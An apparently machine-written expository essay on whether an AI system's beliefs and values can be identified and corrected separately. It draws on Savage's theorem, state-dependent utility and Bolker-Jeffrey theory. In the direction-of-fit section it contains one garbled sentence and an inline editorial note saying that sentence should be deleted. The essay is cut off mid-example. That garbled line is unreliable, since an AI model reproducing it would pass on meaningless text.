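# Separating beliefs from values in learned AI systems so that one can be corrected alone

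## What it means to correct a belief or a value

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and philosophy, describes an agent with a probability function, which represents its beliefs, and a utility function, which represents its values. Researchers now describe trained AI systems in the same way. Suppose a program that advises doctors on kidney disease keeps recommending that they send home patients who should be tested. It may underestimate the chance of disease, which is a false belief, or it may estimate the chance correctly but give too little weight to missing a case, which is a bad value. A developer would want to correct whichever is at fault and leave the other unchanged.

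It is often impossible to tell from behaviour whether a belief or a value has changed. In *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, Thomas Kwa imagines two wealthy donors, April and Autumn, who used to fund malaria prevention. Both thought research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) had a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected benefit was therefore 100,000 lives, fewer than they could save by fighting malaria. Later both switch to funding alignment. April now thinks the research is 10% likely to work, and still counts success as 10 billion lives. Autumn still thinks it is 0.001% likely to work, but because of moral arguments about the long-term future, she now counts success as 100 trillion lives.

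$$0.1 \times 10^{10} \;=\; 10^{9} \;=\; 0.00001 \times 10^{14}$$

April changed her mind about the facts, and Autumn changed her mind about morals. Both now expect a billion lives, so they make the same grants, and nobody could tell from their donations which kind of change each had made.

Kwa's other example is Bart, an investor who holds bonds instead of stocks. Losing money might really hurt him because it is his retirement fund, or he might overrate the chance of a loss because he grew up during a financial crash. Figures on past market returns could help him in the second case but would be irrelevant in the first.

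### The parts of expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Taking it and leaving it are the *acts*, the options open to her. Rain and no rain are the *states*, the ways the world may be that she cannot control. An *outcome* is what an act yields in a state, such as walking home wet. She cares about outcomes for their own sake and about acts for what they bring. The *probability* of a state, on the usual reading, measures how confident she is that it holds. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how strongly she prefers it. The *expected utility* of an act $a$ is then

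$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, U(a(s))$$

where $a(s)$ is the outcome of act $a$ in state $s$. The theory recommends the act with the highest total. With the encyclopedia's numbers, she should take the umbrella:

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Changing either her belief or her values can make her leave it at home. If the probability of rain falls to 0.4, leaving it has an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 for taking it. If the forecast stays the same but she minds getting wet less, with utilities of 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, leaving it has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

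Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act is best. Two agents whose utilities differ only in these ways have the same values, so finding such a difference after a correction doesn't show that the agent's values have changed.

The theory also does not imply that an agent does these sums. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences between acts obey certain axioms, some probability function and some utility function together reproduce those preferences. In his framework, beliefs are about states and desires are about outcomes. The two functions describe the agent's choices, but the proof does not show whether anything inside the agent corresponds to them.

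### Beliefs and values as roles

The usual way to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values is by what should change when the state and the world disagree. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pictured a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record and a value is like the list. Michael Smith later described the difference in terms of how the states function. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when its owner has a perception that *p* is false, whereas a desire for *p* tends to persist and to push its owner towards making *p* true.

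Direction of fit runs into trouble as a definition of belief and desire. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe a driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road but still believes, correctly, that the road is dry. The perception would change her belief only if she took it to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, so the definition assumes what it was meant to explain. Some desires don't fit the definition either, since some fans want a team to win only while it is winning. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds Amartya Sen's finding that Indian women rated their own health better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women knew health care was less available to them and had come to wish for less as a result.

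These cases seem to me-too-neat definitions what exceptions usually are.

(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. The paragraph begins here.)

The exceptions show that Smith's account fails as a definition, but it still roughly describes two roles. Law's own conclusion is harder to set aside. He holds that beliefs are subject to norms of evidence and desires to norms of prudence and morality, and that a single state can be subject to both. A second mark of belief is that the same belief can serve different goals. The belief that a bridge is closed helps a commuter, an ambulance driver and a burglar alike. A value ranks outcomes, and learning that the bridge is closed is no reason to stop wanting to reach the hospital.

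Whether a state is a belief or a value therefore depends on what it does, and a learned system need not have a separate component for each role. A neural network, the kind of system behind current language models, is made up of a huge number of numerical weights. Training repeatedly scores the network's outputs and adjusts the weights to improve the scores, but no step labels a weight "belief" or "goal". Commenters under Wei Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* argued about a similar case, a dog that barks less after someone pokes it with a hot poker. One held that the dog values freedom from pain as much as before and has learned that barking brings pain. Another answered that its brain may have just weakened the connections that trigger barking, and that this is no more a new belief than a new value.

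Some systems do label the information they store. Language agents, which are programs built around a language model, keep records and plans in ordinary sentences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that such systems can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of philosophical accounts. But labeling a note "goal" doesn't determine how the underlying model uses it.

### Three senses of "separable"

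Beliefs and values are *identifiable* from behaviour if all of a system's choices fit only one pair of probability and utility functions. They are *stored apart* if different parts of the system carry them. They are *changeable apart* if someone has a method that alters one without altering the other. These three properties are easy to confuse, but none of them guarantees the others.

A program could keep its probabilities in one file and its utilities in another, so that its author can edit either. But an outsider who sees only the program's choices is no better off than someone watching April and Autumn. If the outsider can only retrain the program by rewarding good choices, the retraining may alter either file, since a change to either can produce the rewarded choice.

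Someone could use one probability function and one utility function to compute a choice for every possible set of options, record the choices in a giant table, and then discard both functions. An observer who can assume that each outcome is worth the same in every state can use Savage's theorem to recover the pair from the table. Without that assumption, many pairs fit. The table doesn't store beliefs and values separately, but the observer could still change the belief alone by recomputing every entry. If she can rewrite only a few entries, the resulting table may not fit any single pair.

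Some evidence on identifiability exists for language models, but only for beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, often with stated payoffs. For example, if a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to act whenever the probability exceeds $1/(r+1)$, so $r = 2$ gives a threshold of one in three. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with a single hidden number per case, which they read as a degree of belief. For highly capable models, that number ranked held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and often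 acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful description of the stronger models. But the experimenters supplied many of the payoffs, which removes much of the difficulty that Kwa's donors pose. The result also doesn't show what a model values when nobody tells it what to care about, and Smolin and Wilder don't settle how a model represents a belief internally.

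### When a correction succeeds

Suppose April's 10% estimate is a mistake and someone tries to return it to 0.001%. The correction *works* if she gives the lower figure and acts on it. It *carries over* if she also turns down bets on the research and gives the same odds to a friend with quite different aims. It *lasts* if the new estimate survives later conversations and, for a trained system, further training. It is *specific* if she values lives exactly as before and keeps her unrelated beliefs.

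Correcting the observed choice is the weakest of these, because an error in a value can cancel an error in a belief. A commenter on Kwa's post considers a startup with a 10% chance of making $9 billion. A founder might find it more comfortable to think of a 90% chance of $1 billion, and the expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. Suppose the founder then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. The honest estimate rises to about 18%, for an expected $1.64 billion, while the comfortable one rises to about 95%, for an expected $0.95 billion. To match the higher figure with a $1 billion payoff, the founder would need a probability of 164%. Changing one payoff to offset a wrong probability therefore fails when new evidence arrives, though rescaling the worth of every option in every state would still work.

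To check whether a correction to a language model lasts, researchers need to sample its answers repeatedly, because the model's belief can shift as it reasons and one good answer could be luck. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability, about half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

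A correction can be specific and still change other attitudes. If April lowers her estimate, she should also expect fewer published results and lose interest in funding the field, since she wanted to fund it only for the lives it might save. A correction that left those attitudes unchanged would be incomplete. The hard part is deciding which changes follow from the new belief and which are damage.

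### Wei Dai's question

All of this takes for granted that preferences divide into beliefs and values. Dai asks why they should, and splits the question in two.

Expected utility theory requires Independence, which means that what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world must not depend on what it thinks happens in others. Dai thinks human preferences clearly satisfy this at least approximately, and is puzzled that they do. They don't satisfy it exactly. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with 100 lottery tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people prefer the option that can pay $2,500. No pair of probability and utility functions fits both choices,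 so someone who makes them has no exact pair of functions to correct.

The other part concerns the representation. Dai notes that even where a probability function and a utility function fit, Vladimir Nesov had shown that two probability functions can be used instead, and that these can be mixed until neither is clearly the "beliefs". This leaves open why people have the particular division they have. One reply in the discussion was that the division saves work, because only half of the pair needs updating when evidence comes in, and that it lets people with different aims share their conclusions without sharing all their evidence. Another was that beliefs free of values make better building blocks for planning, and that sea slugs and robot vacuum cleaners lack the separation because its benefits wouldn't justify the added complexity. These are plausible reasons for a capable system to develop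 something like the division, but they don't show that training will produce it, or produce it cleanly. Dai also raises the possibility that the human division is an accident of evolution, without claiming that this is likely.

People tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that values can't, and some proposals for AI rely on this distinction. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an AI works out what an idealised humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones, while it treats their values with much more respect. If the line between beliefs and values is only a choice of description, that choice determines what the AI may overwrite and what it has to leave alone. The same applies to a developer who wants to correct a model's beliefs without changing its values.

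## Why choices do not fix a single probability and utility

Suppose an observer knew which option April and Autumn would each pick from every possible pair, and not only which charities they fund. She could use Savage's theorem to work out what each donor believes and values only if she also made an assumption that no choice can test. The theorem is correct, but many economists and statisticians rely on this assumption when they take the theorem to show that people's bets reveal their probabilities.

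### What Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann, proved

Theorists before Savage took either utilities or probabilities as given and derived the other. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in effect assumed that money has a fixed value, and derived an agent's probabilities from the odds at which she bets. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from gambles with known odds and derived her utilities. Savage assumed neither and started only with her preferences between acts, for which he laid down axioms.

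Savage's axioms require that a person's preferences rank every pair of acts without going in circles, and that a state in which two acts have the same outcome not affect which of them she prefers. P3 requires that if she prefers one outcome to another, she prefers it in every state that matters to her choices. P4 requires that if she would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads, she would do so whatever the prize. The remaining axioms are more technical, such as one requiring that the states can be divided finely enough.

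Savage's proof has two stages, as Gaifman and Liu (2015) explain in *Context-Dependent Utilities*. He first counts rain as more probable than heads if the agent would rather bet on rain than on heads for the same prize, and shows that exactly one probability function agrees with all such comparisons. He then uses those probabilities to measure utility. If she is indifferent between a concert ticket and a 30% chance of a holiday with nothing otherwise, the ticket is worth 30% as much to her as the holiday. Her utilities are then unique apart from changes of scale that don't affect any choice.

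Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached the same conclusion in 1963 with simpler mathematics. They used a finite number of states, such as which horse wins a race, and let each outcome be a lottery with known odds, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. The known odds provide a scale for utility from the start. But both theorems yield a single pair of probability and utility only if an outcome has the same utility in every state.

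### Deriving a second pair

An agent has a *state-dependent utility* if the same outcome is worth different amounts to her in different states. Aumann raised this possibility in the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987, with an example like this one. A man thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving an operation, and money would be worth only a third as much to him without her. He would therefore rather win $100 if she survives than win $100 if a fair coin lands heads. An observer who assumes that $100 is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he thinks she has a 75% chance of surviving.

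The same thing can happen with any agent who obeys Savage's axioms, as Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D*. Take an agent whose choices fit a probability function $p$ and a state-independent utility $u$, with states $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Pick any other probability function $q$ that is positive wherever $p$ is, and give each outcome $x$ a new utility in each state:

$$v_i(x) = \frac{p_i}{q_i}\, u(x)$$

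Then for any act $f$,

$$\sum_i q_i\, v_i(f(s_i)) \;=\; \sum_i q_i\, \frac{p_i}{q_i}\, u(f(s_i)) \;=\; \sum_i p_i\, u(f(s_i))$$

The first step substitutes the definition of $v_i$, and the second cancels $q_i$. Every act has the same expected utility under $q$ and $v$ as under $p$ and $u$, so agents with these two pairs make the same choices from any set of options.

The walker with the umbrella thought rain was 60% likely. Suppose she thinks instead that it is 20% likely. The formula multiplies her utilities by 3 in rain (0.6/0.2) and by a half in dry weather (0.4/0.8):

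| | Rain (0.2) | No rain (0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 15 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The totals are still 5 and 4. On this description, she thinks rain is unlikely but cares much more about what happens to her if it rains. Offering her more bets on the weather wouldn't show which description is right, because the same factors apply to the prizes.

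Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) gives a formula for this case that changes the probabilities and utilities but leaves the choices the same. It multiplies the probabilities by any bounded positive function of the state, rescales them to add up to one, and divides the utilities by the same function.

The probability $q$ only has to be positive for every state that affects the agent's choices. With finitely many states, as Baccelli points out, an observer could describe every agent who obeys Savage's axioms as thinking all the states equally likely. The observer would then say that two people who bet on different horses have the same beliefs about the race and differ only in what they care about. If an agent's choices never depend on what she would get in some state, she may give that state zero probability, or she may think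 it possible and not care what she gets there.

### Why the axioms cannot exclude it

P3 and P4 rule out only some kinds of state-dependent utility. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, describe a man who is neutral about financial risk if he is alive and averse to it if he is dead, perhaps because he could cope with random losses better while alive. Suppose his utility of wealth is the number of dollars if he is alive and the square root of that number if he is dead. One event has a probability of 1/20 and can happen only if he is alive, and another has a probability of 1/3 and can happen only if he is dead. With $100 at stake, he prefers to bet on the less likely event (an expected utility of 5, compared with 3.3), but with $25 at stake, he prefers the more likely one (1.7, compared with 1.25). P4 does not allow his preference between the two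 bets to change with the stake in this way.

Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number can't change which of two outcomes is better in that state, so P3 still holds. P4 also holds, because the change in the probabilities cancels the change in the utilities, and every bet keeps its old value whatever the prize. A stricter axiom about preferences between acts wouldn't help, because the original and rescaled pairs of probability and utility produce the same preferences, and any such axiom has to treat them alike. Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors therefore called state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

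A defender of Savage might reply that these examples describe the outcomes badly. For Aumann's husband, having $100 with his wife alive would be a different outcome from having it without her. Savage made a similar argument about someone packing for a picnic, who may want a bathing suit if there is water nearby and a tennis racquet if there isn't. Savage argued that the outcomes should be things like a refreshing swim with friends rather than having a bathing suit.

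But his theorem also needs *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state, and these are harder to imagine when outcomes are more detailed. Gaifman and Liu note that some act would have to give her the enjoyment of that swim while she sits on a shadeless beach with a racquet. Savage's example of a cook who may add a sixth egg to an omelette has the same problem, since some act would have to yield a good six-egg omelette when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough for problems with finitely many acts, states and outcomes. This removes most of the impossible acts, but someone still has to assume that the difference in value between the two remaining constant acts is the same in every state.

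An agent's choices determine only the product $p_i\,u(x)$ for each outcome in each state, up to a common scale and a constant added in each state. In 1987, Herman Rubin used axioms weaker than Savage's to show that a rational agent can still be modelled as maximising a sum of such terms, but that the axioms provide no way to separate the utility from the prior, which is the probability the agent starts with.

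### Dollars and yen

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example of state-dependent utility that involves no strong feelings. An agent is betting on an exchange rate that will turn out to be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. She is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100, winning a dollar if it is 125 and winning a dollar if it is 150. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at every exchange rate will conclude that she gives each rate a probability of 1/3.

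Another observer sees the same choices but counts in yen. To him, the agent is indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third. If a yen is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the first state the most likely, since a smaller prize there is just as attractive. Her probabilities must satisfy

$$100\,q_1 = 125\,q_2 = 150\,q_3, \qquad q_1 + q_2 + q_3 = 1$$

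which puts them in the ratio 15 : 12 : 10.

| Yen to the dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if dollars are constant in value | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Probability if yen are constant in value | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |

The observers will predict the same choice whenever she is offered new bets. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 and one that pays 140 yen if the rate is 150. The first observer values the dollar bet at 0.333 and the yen bet at 0.311, because 140 yen would be worth about 93 cents at a rate of 150. The second observer values them at 40.5 and 37.8. Both expect her to take the dollar bet, and the ratio of the two values is the same for both observers.

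Each observer uses a state-independent utility function, one for dollars and the other for yen. So even someone who insists that utility must not depend on the state still has to say which prizes keep their value from state to state. If the agent lives in Osaka and spends only yen, that might favour the second observer, but that fact doesn't appear in her bets. Possibly neither currency keeps its value for her.

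Ramsey tried to avoid this kind of difficulty by starting with an event of probability one half. His test was whether, for any two prizes $x$ and $y$, an agent is indifferent between getting $x$ if the event happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and getting them the other way round. But in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) shows that the same indifference fits a probability of one third if prizes are worth twice as much to her when the event happens as when it doesn't. Ramsey also required that she not care whether the event happens, which is meant to exclude such cases, but Baccelli objects that this amounts to assuming the problem solved.

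### What the choices do fix

Tripling the walker's utilities in rain did not change her preference for being dry rather than wet in the rain. Such a change also doesn't affect which of two improvements matters more to her in a given state, or how averse she is to gambling with money there. Baccelli's 2021 paper points out that a complete record of an agent's choices leaves her beliefs almost entirely undetermined, but determines how outcomes rank within each state that matters to her choices and the relative sizes of the differences between them. Baccelli adds that, for most decision theorists, measuring utility involves nothing more than this.

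Values are not necessarily easier to recover than beliefs, because the choices don't fix how much an outcome in one state matters compared with an outcome in another, and that is often the value in dispute. In the kidney disease example, a missed case can occur only if the patient is ill, and a needless test only if the patient is well. We might infer from the program's recommendations that it ranks testing ill patients above sending them home, but not how much worse it rates a missed case than a needless test.

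The asymmetry also depends on the observer knowing which states and outcomes the agent distinguishes. It is specific to Savage's framework, which assigns probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes. Richard Jeffrey's theory assigns both to the same propositions, which allows probabilities and utilities to mix in a different way.

Baccelli himself shows that the asymmetry can disappear when an agent's probabilities and utilities may both depend on what she chooses to do. A manager, for instance, may be able to make high profits more likely by working harder, though the effort lowers her utility. In one of his examples, an act pays 49, 25 or 1, depending on the state. An agent who gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between this act and a sure 25. A second agent is averse to risk, with a utility equal to the square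 root of the amount, but expects the act to turn out better, giving the states probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. This agent is also indifferent, because the act's expected utility is 5, the square root of 25.

If each act has its own probability and utility, the agent's choices no longer fix her attitude to risk either. This is a much larger departure from Savage. It would be far-fetched to suppose that an agent's beliefs about the weather depend on which bet she takes, but it is more plausible that beliefs depend on the act for systems whose actions can change which state occurs.

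### Probabilities that include an aversion to loss

People who work in finance often use probabilities that combine belief and value in just this way. Consider Bart, the investor who prefers bonds. Suppose he thinks a crash is 20% likely, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to him after a crash, when his retirement fund has shrunk. The odds at which he would accept small bets on a crash then correspond to a probability of

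$$\pi_{\text{crash}} = \frac{0.2 \times 2}{0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

This one-third is his *risk-neutral probability* of a crash. Someone who cared only about expected dollars and believed a crash was one-third likely would accept the same small bets. In general, a state's risk-neutral probability is its probability times the value of an extra dollar in that state, rescaled so that the results for all states add up to one.

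Suppose a share would gain $10 if there is no crash and lose $25 if there is one. Bart's expected gain is $3 under his own beliefs, but under his risk-neutral probabilities he has an expected loss of about $1.67, so he stays in bonds. Traders do much the same calculation with risk-neutral probabilities inferred from market prices. They value an option (a right to buy or sell at a set price) at its average payoff under those probabilities, discounted for interest. They don't need to know how much of a high probability of a crash is due to pessimism and how much to the pain of losing money in one.

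Karni and Schmeidler's 1991 paper uses the same idea to repair a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had proved that an investor who dislikes risk will buy some of a risky asset if its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. If utility depends on the state, many probabilities fit the investor's choices, so "expected return" has no definite meaning. Karni and Schmeidler choose the probabilities for which an extra dollar adds the same utility in every state at the investor's present wealth, and Arrow's theorem then holds. They warn that these probabilities need not represent the investor's beliefs and can change with the investor's wealth, even without new evidence.

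The decision theorist Robert Nau accepts such probabilities. He treats betting rates for money as the observable part of a person's beliefs, and argues that she can update them on new evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, without anyone identifying her "true" prior. But this works only if, given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, she has no interest in the outcome of the experiment that produces the evidence and no influence over it. His approach may be enough to predict what an investor will buy, but it doesn't help determine whether Bart is mistaken about crashes.

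### Ways to single out one probability

Morris DeGroot avoided the problem by taking the relation "at least as likely as" between events as basic, whereas Savage had derived it from bets. If an agent's comparisons obey suitable axioms, only one probability function fits them. Choices fix the products of probability and utility, so an observer who has that function can divide by the probabilities to recover the utilities, even if they depend on the state. But an observer who can't infer the comparisons from choices has to ask the agent for them. Nau, quoted in Baccelli's 2019 paper, calls the answers "unsubstantiated verbal reports". People can misreport what they believe, and a language model's stated probability may not be the one that guides its decisions.

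Another approach adds hypothetical choices. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) imagine a football fan deciding whether to watch a match in an open stadium or on television at home. They ask him to compare situations that include the weather, such as being in the stadium in the rain and being at home in sunshine. They also ask him to compare lotteries over such situations with known odds. Because the odds are known, his answers measure how much he values each outcome in each state, on a single scale. Karni and Schmeidler then assume that these preferences are consistent with his actual choices between acts, and prove that under further conditions only one probability function fits both.

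The woman's choices about the umbrella fix the difference between taking it and leaving it at 3 in rain and 2 in dry weather, with probability and utility already multiplied together. If her answers about hypothetical lotteries show utility differences of 5 in each state, dividing gives probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather. If they show differences of 15 in rain and 2.5 in dry weather, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Without the lottery answers, her choices fit both descriptions.

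Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind developed this approach in 1983, and Schervish and his co-authors considered a similar one in which an auxiliary experiment with known odds settles the state. The approach's weakness is that nobody can let the fan choose between rain and sunshine. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine an actual situation with this kind of choice, so in practice the observer again has to rely on what people say they would do. The approach also depends heavily on the consistency assumption, which could fail if an agent values an outcome differently when an experiment decides the state.

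Several economists have tried to identify an agent's beliefs from choices that can influence the state. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land, which changes how long he is likely to live. Karni's 2008 theory combines such actions with bets and new information, and under its axioms the probabilities are unique. But influence is not always enough to identify beliefs, since Baccelli's example shows that an action's effects on probability and on utility can cancel out.

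The simplest course is to treat state-independence as a convention, which is how Karni describes Savage's use of it. This convention makes the probabilities unique and does no harm if the aim is only to describe choices already observed. It also remains harmless under some kinds of learning. Karni and Schmeidler note in their 1991 paper that if an agent learns that an event has occurred, rival priors updated by Bayes' rule still lead to the same choices.

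However, that guarantee does not cover every kind of new information. Karni cites work on insurance for people who can affect their own risk. An insurer may describe a client's present choices correctly but assign him the wrong probabilities and utilities. When new information calls for a different policy, the insurer may misjudge what the client will prefer and offer one he will buy but that gives him the wrong incentives to take care.

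## How probability and desirability can be mixed in Jeffrey's theory

Savage assigned probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes, but in 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory that uses only propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I go for a swim". The agent assigns each proposition both a probability $P$ and a desirability $V$. Her own acts are propositions too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they differ from the others only in that she can choose to make them true.

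The desirability of a proposition is its expected utility given that it is true. If $A$ can come about in several mutually exclusive ways $A_1, \dots, A_n$, then

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid A)\, V(A_i)$$

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies this to the refreshing swim that Savage treated as an outcome. Suppose the swimmer thinks she has a 10% chance of getting cramp, and gives a desirability of 10 to a swim without cramp and −40 to a swim with it. The swim then has a desirability of 5. The −40 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. Ethan Bolker's axioms for the theory assume that every proposition can be divided further like this, so no proposition has a value independent of the agent's beliefs.

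On the philosopher James Joyce's reading in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, an agent prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is. She can therefore rank things she doesn't choose, such as tomorrow's weather, as well as her own options.

One attraction of Jeffrey's theory is that an agent never has to rank things she considers impossible, like the good omelette made with a rotten egg that Savage's theorem requires. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends Jeffrey's approach for this reason and because an agent who is part of the world should be able to have beliefs about what she will do. But as Bolker and Jeffrey both recognised, a smaller set of preferences determines probabilities and utilities less tightly.

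### Two measures and a ratio

Vladimir Nesov described this looseness in a simple form in 2009. Multiply each proposition's probability by its desirability and call the result $Q$:

$$Q(A) = P(A)\,V(A), \qquad V(A) = \frac{Q(A)}{P(A)}$$

If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the probability of "$A$ or $B$" is $P(A) + P(B)$. Its desirability is the average of $V(A)$ and $V(B)$, weighted by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$. Multiplying that average by $P(A) + P(B)$ gives $Q(A) + Q(B)$, where $Q$ is probability times desirability. So $Q$ adds up over exclusive events just as $P$ does.

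If there are finitely many cases, we can add a constant to the utilities to make them all positive, then rescale them so that $Q$ sums to one. $Q$ then has every formal property of a probability function, and the agent can update it on evidence by Bayes' rule. We can't tell from the mathematics alone that $P$, rather than $Q$, represents her beliefs. If we replaced $P$ with a blend of 80% $P$ and 20% $Q$, and $Q$ with a blend of 80% $Q$ and 20% $P$, her ranking of propositions would stay the same.

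The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant turned this into a picture, which his colleague Abram Demski wrote up. Each event is an arrow from the origin to the point $(P, Q)$. The arrow's slope is the event's desirability, so the agent prefers events whose arrows have greater slopes. Placing the arrows of two mutually exclusive events end to end gives the arrow for the event that either one happens. Every arrow points to the right of the vertical axis, because probabilities are positive.

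Her preferences depend only on the order of the slopes. Stretching the picture vertically keeps that order and multiplies all her utilities by the same number. Sliding each arrow's tip up in proportion to its probability also keeps the order, and adds a constant to her utilities. Sliding each tip sideways in proportion to its height can also keep the order, but it changes her probabilities. In general, a linear change of the plane keeps every preference if it doesn't reflect the plane and all the arrows still point to the right.

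Bolker had already proved that there are no other possibilities. Under his axioms, two pairs $(P, V)$ and $(P', V')$ fit the same preferences if and only if there are numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ such that

$$P' = P\,(cV + d), \qquad V' = \frac{aV + b}{cV + d}$$

where $ad - bc$ is positive, $cV + d$ is positive for every proposition, and $cV + d$ equals 1 for the certain proposition, the one that is true whatever happens. The condition on $ad - bc$ excludes reflections. It makes $V'$ rise whenever $V$ does, since the derivative of $V'$ with respect to $V$ is $(ad - bc)/(cV + d)^2$. The conditions on $cV + d$ keep the new probabilities positive and make them sum to one. If $c$ is zero, the probabilities stay the same and the utilities change only in scale. According to Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, it was the logician Kurt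 Gödel who suggested this structure to Jeffrey.

### Two paths

Demski's example has a traveller who can take a left path or a right path and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She considers all four combinations equally likely. Setting $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 1$ gives a second description of her:

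| Case | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |

On the original description, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right has −0.25. On the new one, going left has

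$$V'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.375 \times 0.67 - 0.1875 \times 0.67}{0.375 + 0.1875} \approx 0.22$$

and going right has about −0.29. She goes left either way, and every other comparison between propositions also comes out the same.

Her apparent beliefs, however, are different. On the original description, she thinks each world is 50% likely whichever path she takes. On the new description, Left World has a probability of 2/3 if she goes left and 2/7 if she goes right, so her choice is evidence about which world she is in. An observer who took the new description literally might try to correct this belief about the paths, even though she has no such belief on the original description.

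The value of $c$ was arbitrary. Any number between −1 and 1 keeps the four probabilities positive, and the probability of Left World given that she goes left can then be anything between 0 and 80%. With $c = -0.5$, going left would be evidence for Right World.

Still, this leaves an observer much less freedom than state-dependent utility does in Savage's framework. With the desirability of the certain proposition set at zero, as here, the formula for probability becomes $P' = P(cV + 1)$ and only $c$ is left to choose. A positive $c$ raises the probability of all good news and lowers that of all bad news. Propositions as desirable as the certain one keep their old probabilities, which is why Left World is still 50% likely overall.

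Bolker's impartiality axiom helps explain what the preferences do and don't fix. Suppose the agent finds $A$ and $B$ equally desirable, and $C$ better than both. If $A$ is less likely than $B$, then $C$ makes up more of "$A$ or $C$" than of "$B$ or $C$", so she should prefer "$A$ or $C$". Her preference therefore shows which of $A$ and $B$ she considers more likely, and the axiom requires the answer to be the same whatever $C$ is. But this test works only for equally desirable propositions. Mixing multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. It can change only the ratio between propositions that differ in desirability, such as finding the city and meeting the bandits.

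Samet and Schmeidler describe the exchange as one between optimism and contentment. They imagine a researcher, Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal. Here are two descriptions of her, using the numbers from one of their examples:

| | Rejection | Revision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability, more optimistic | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
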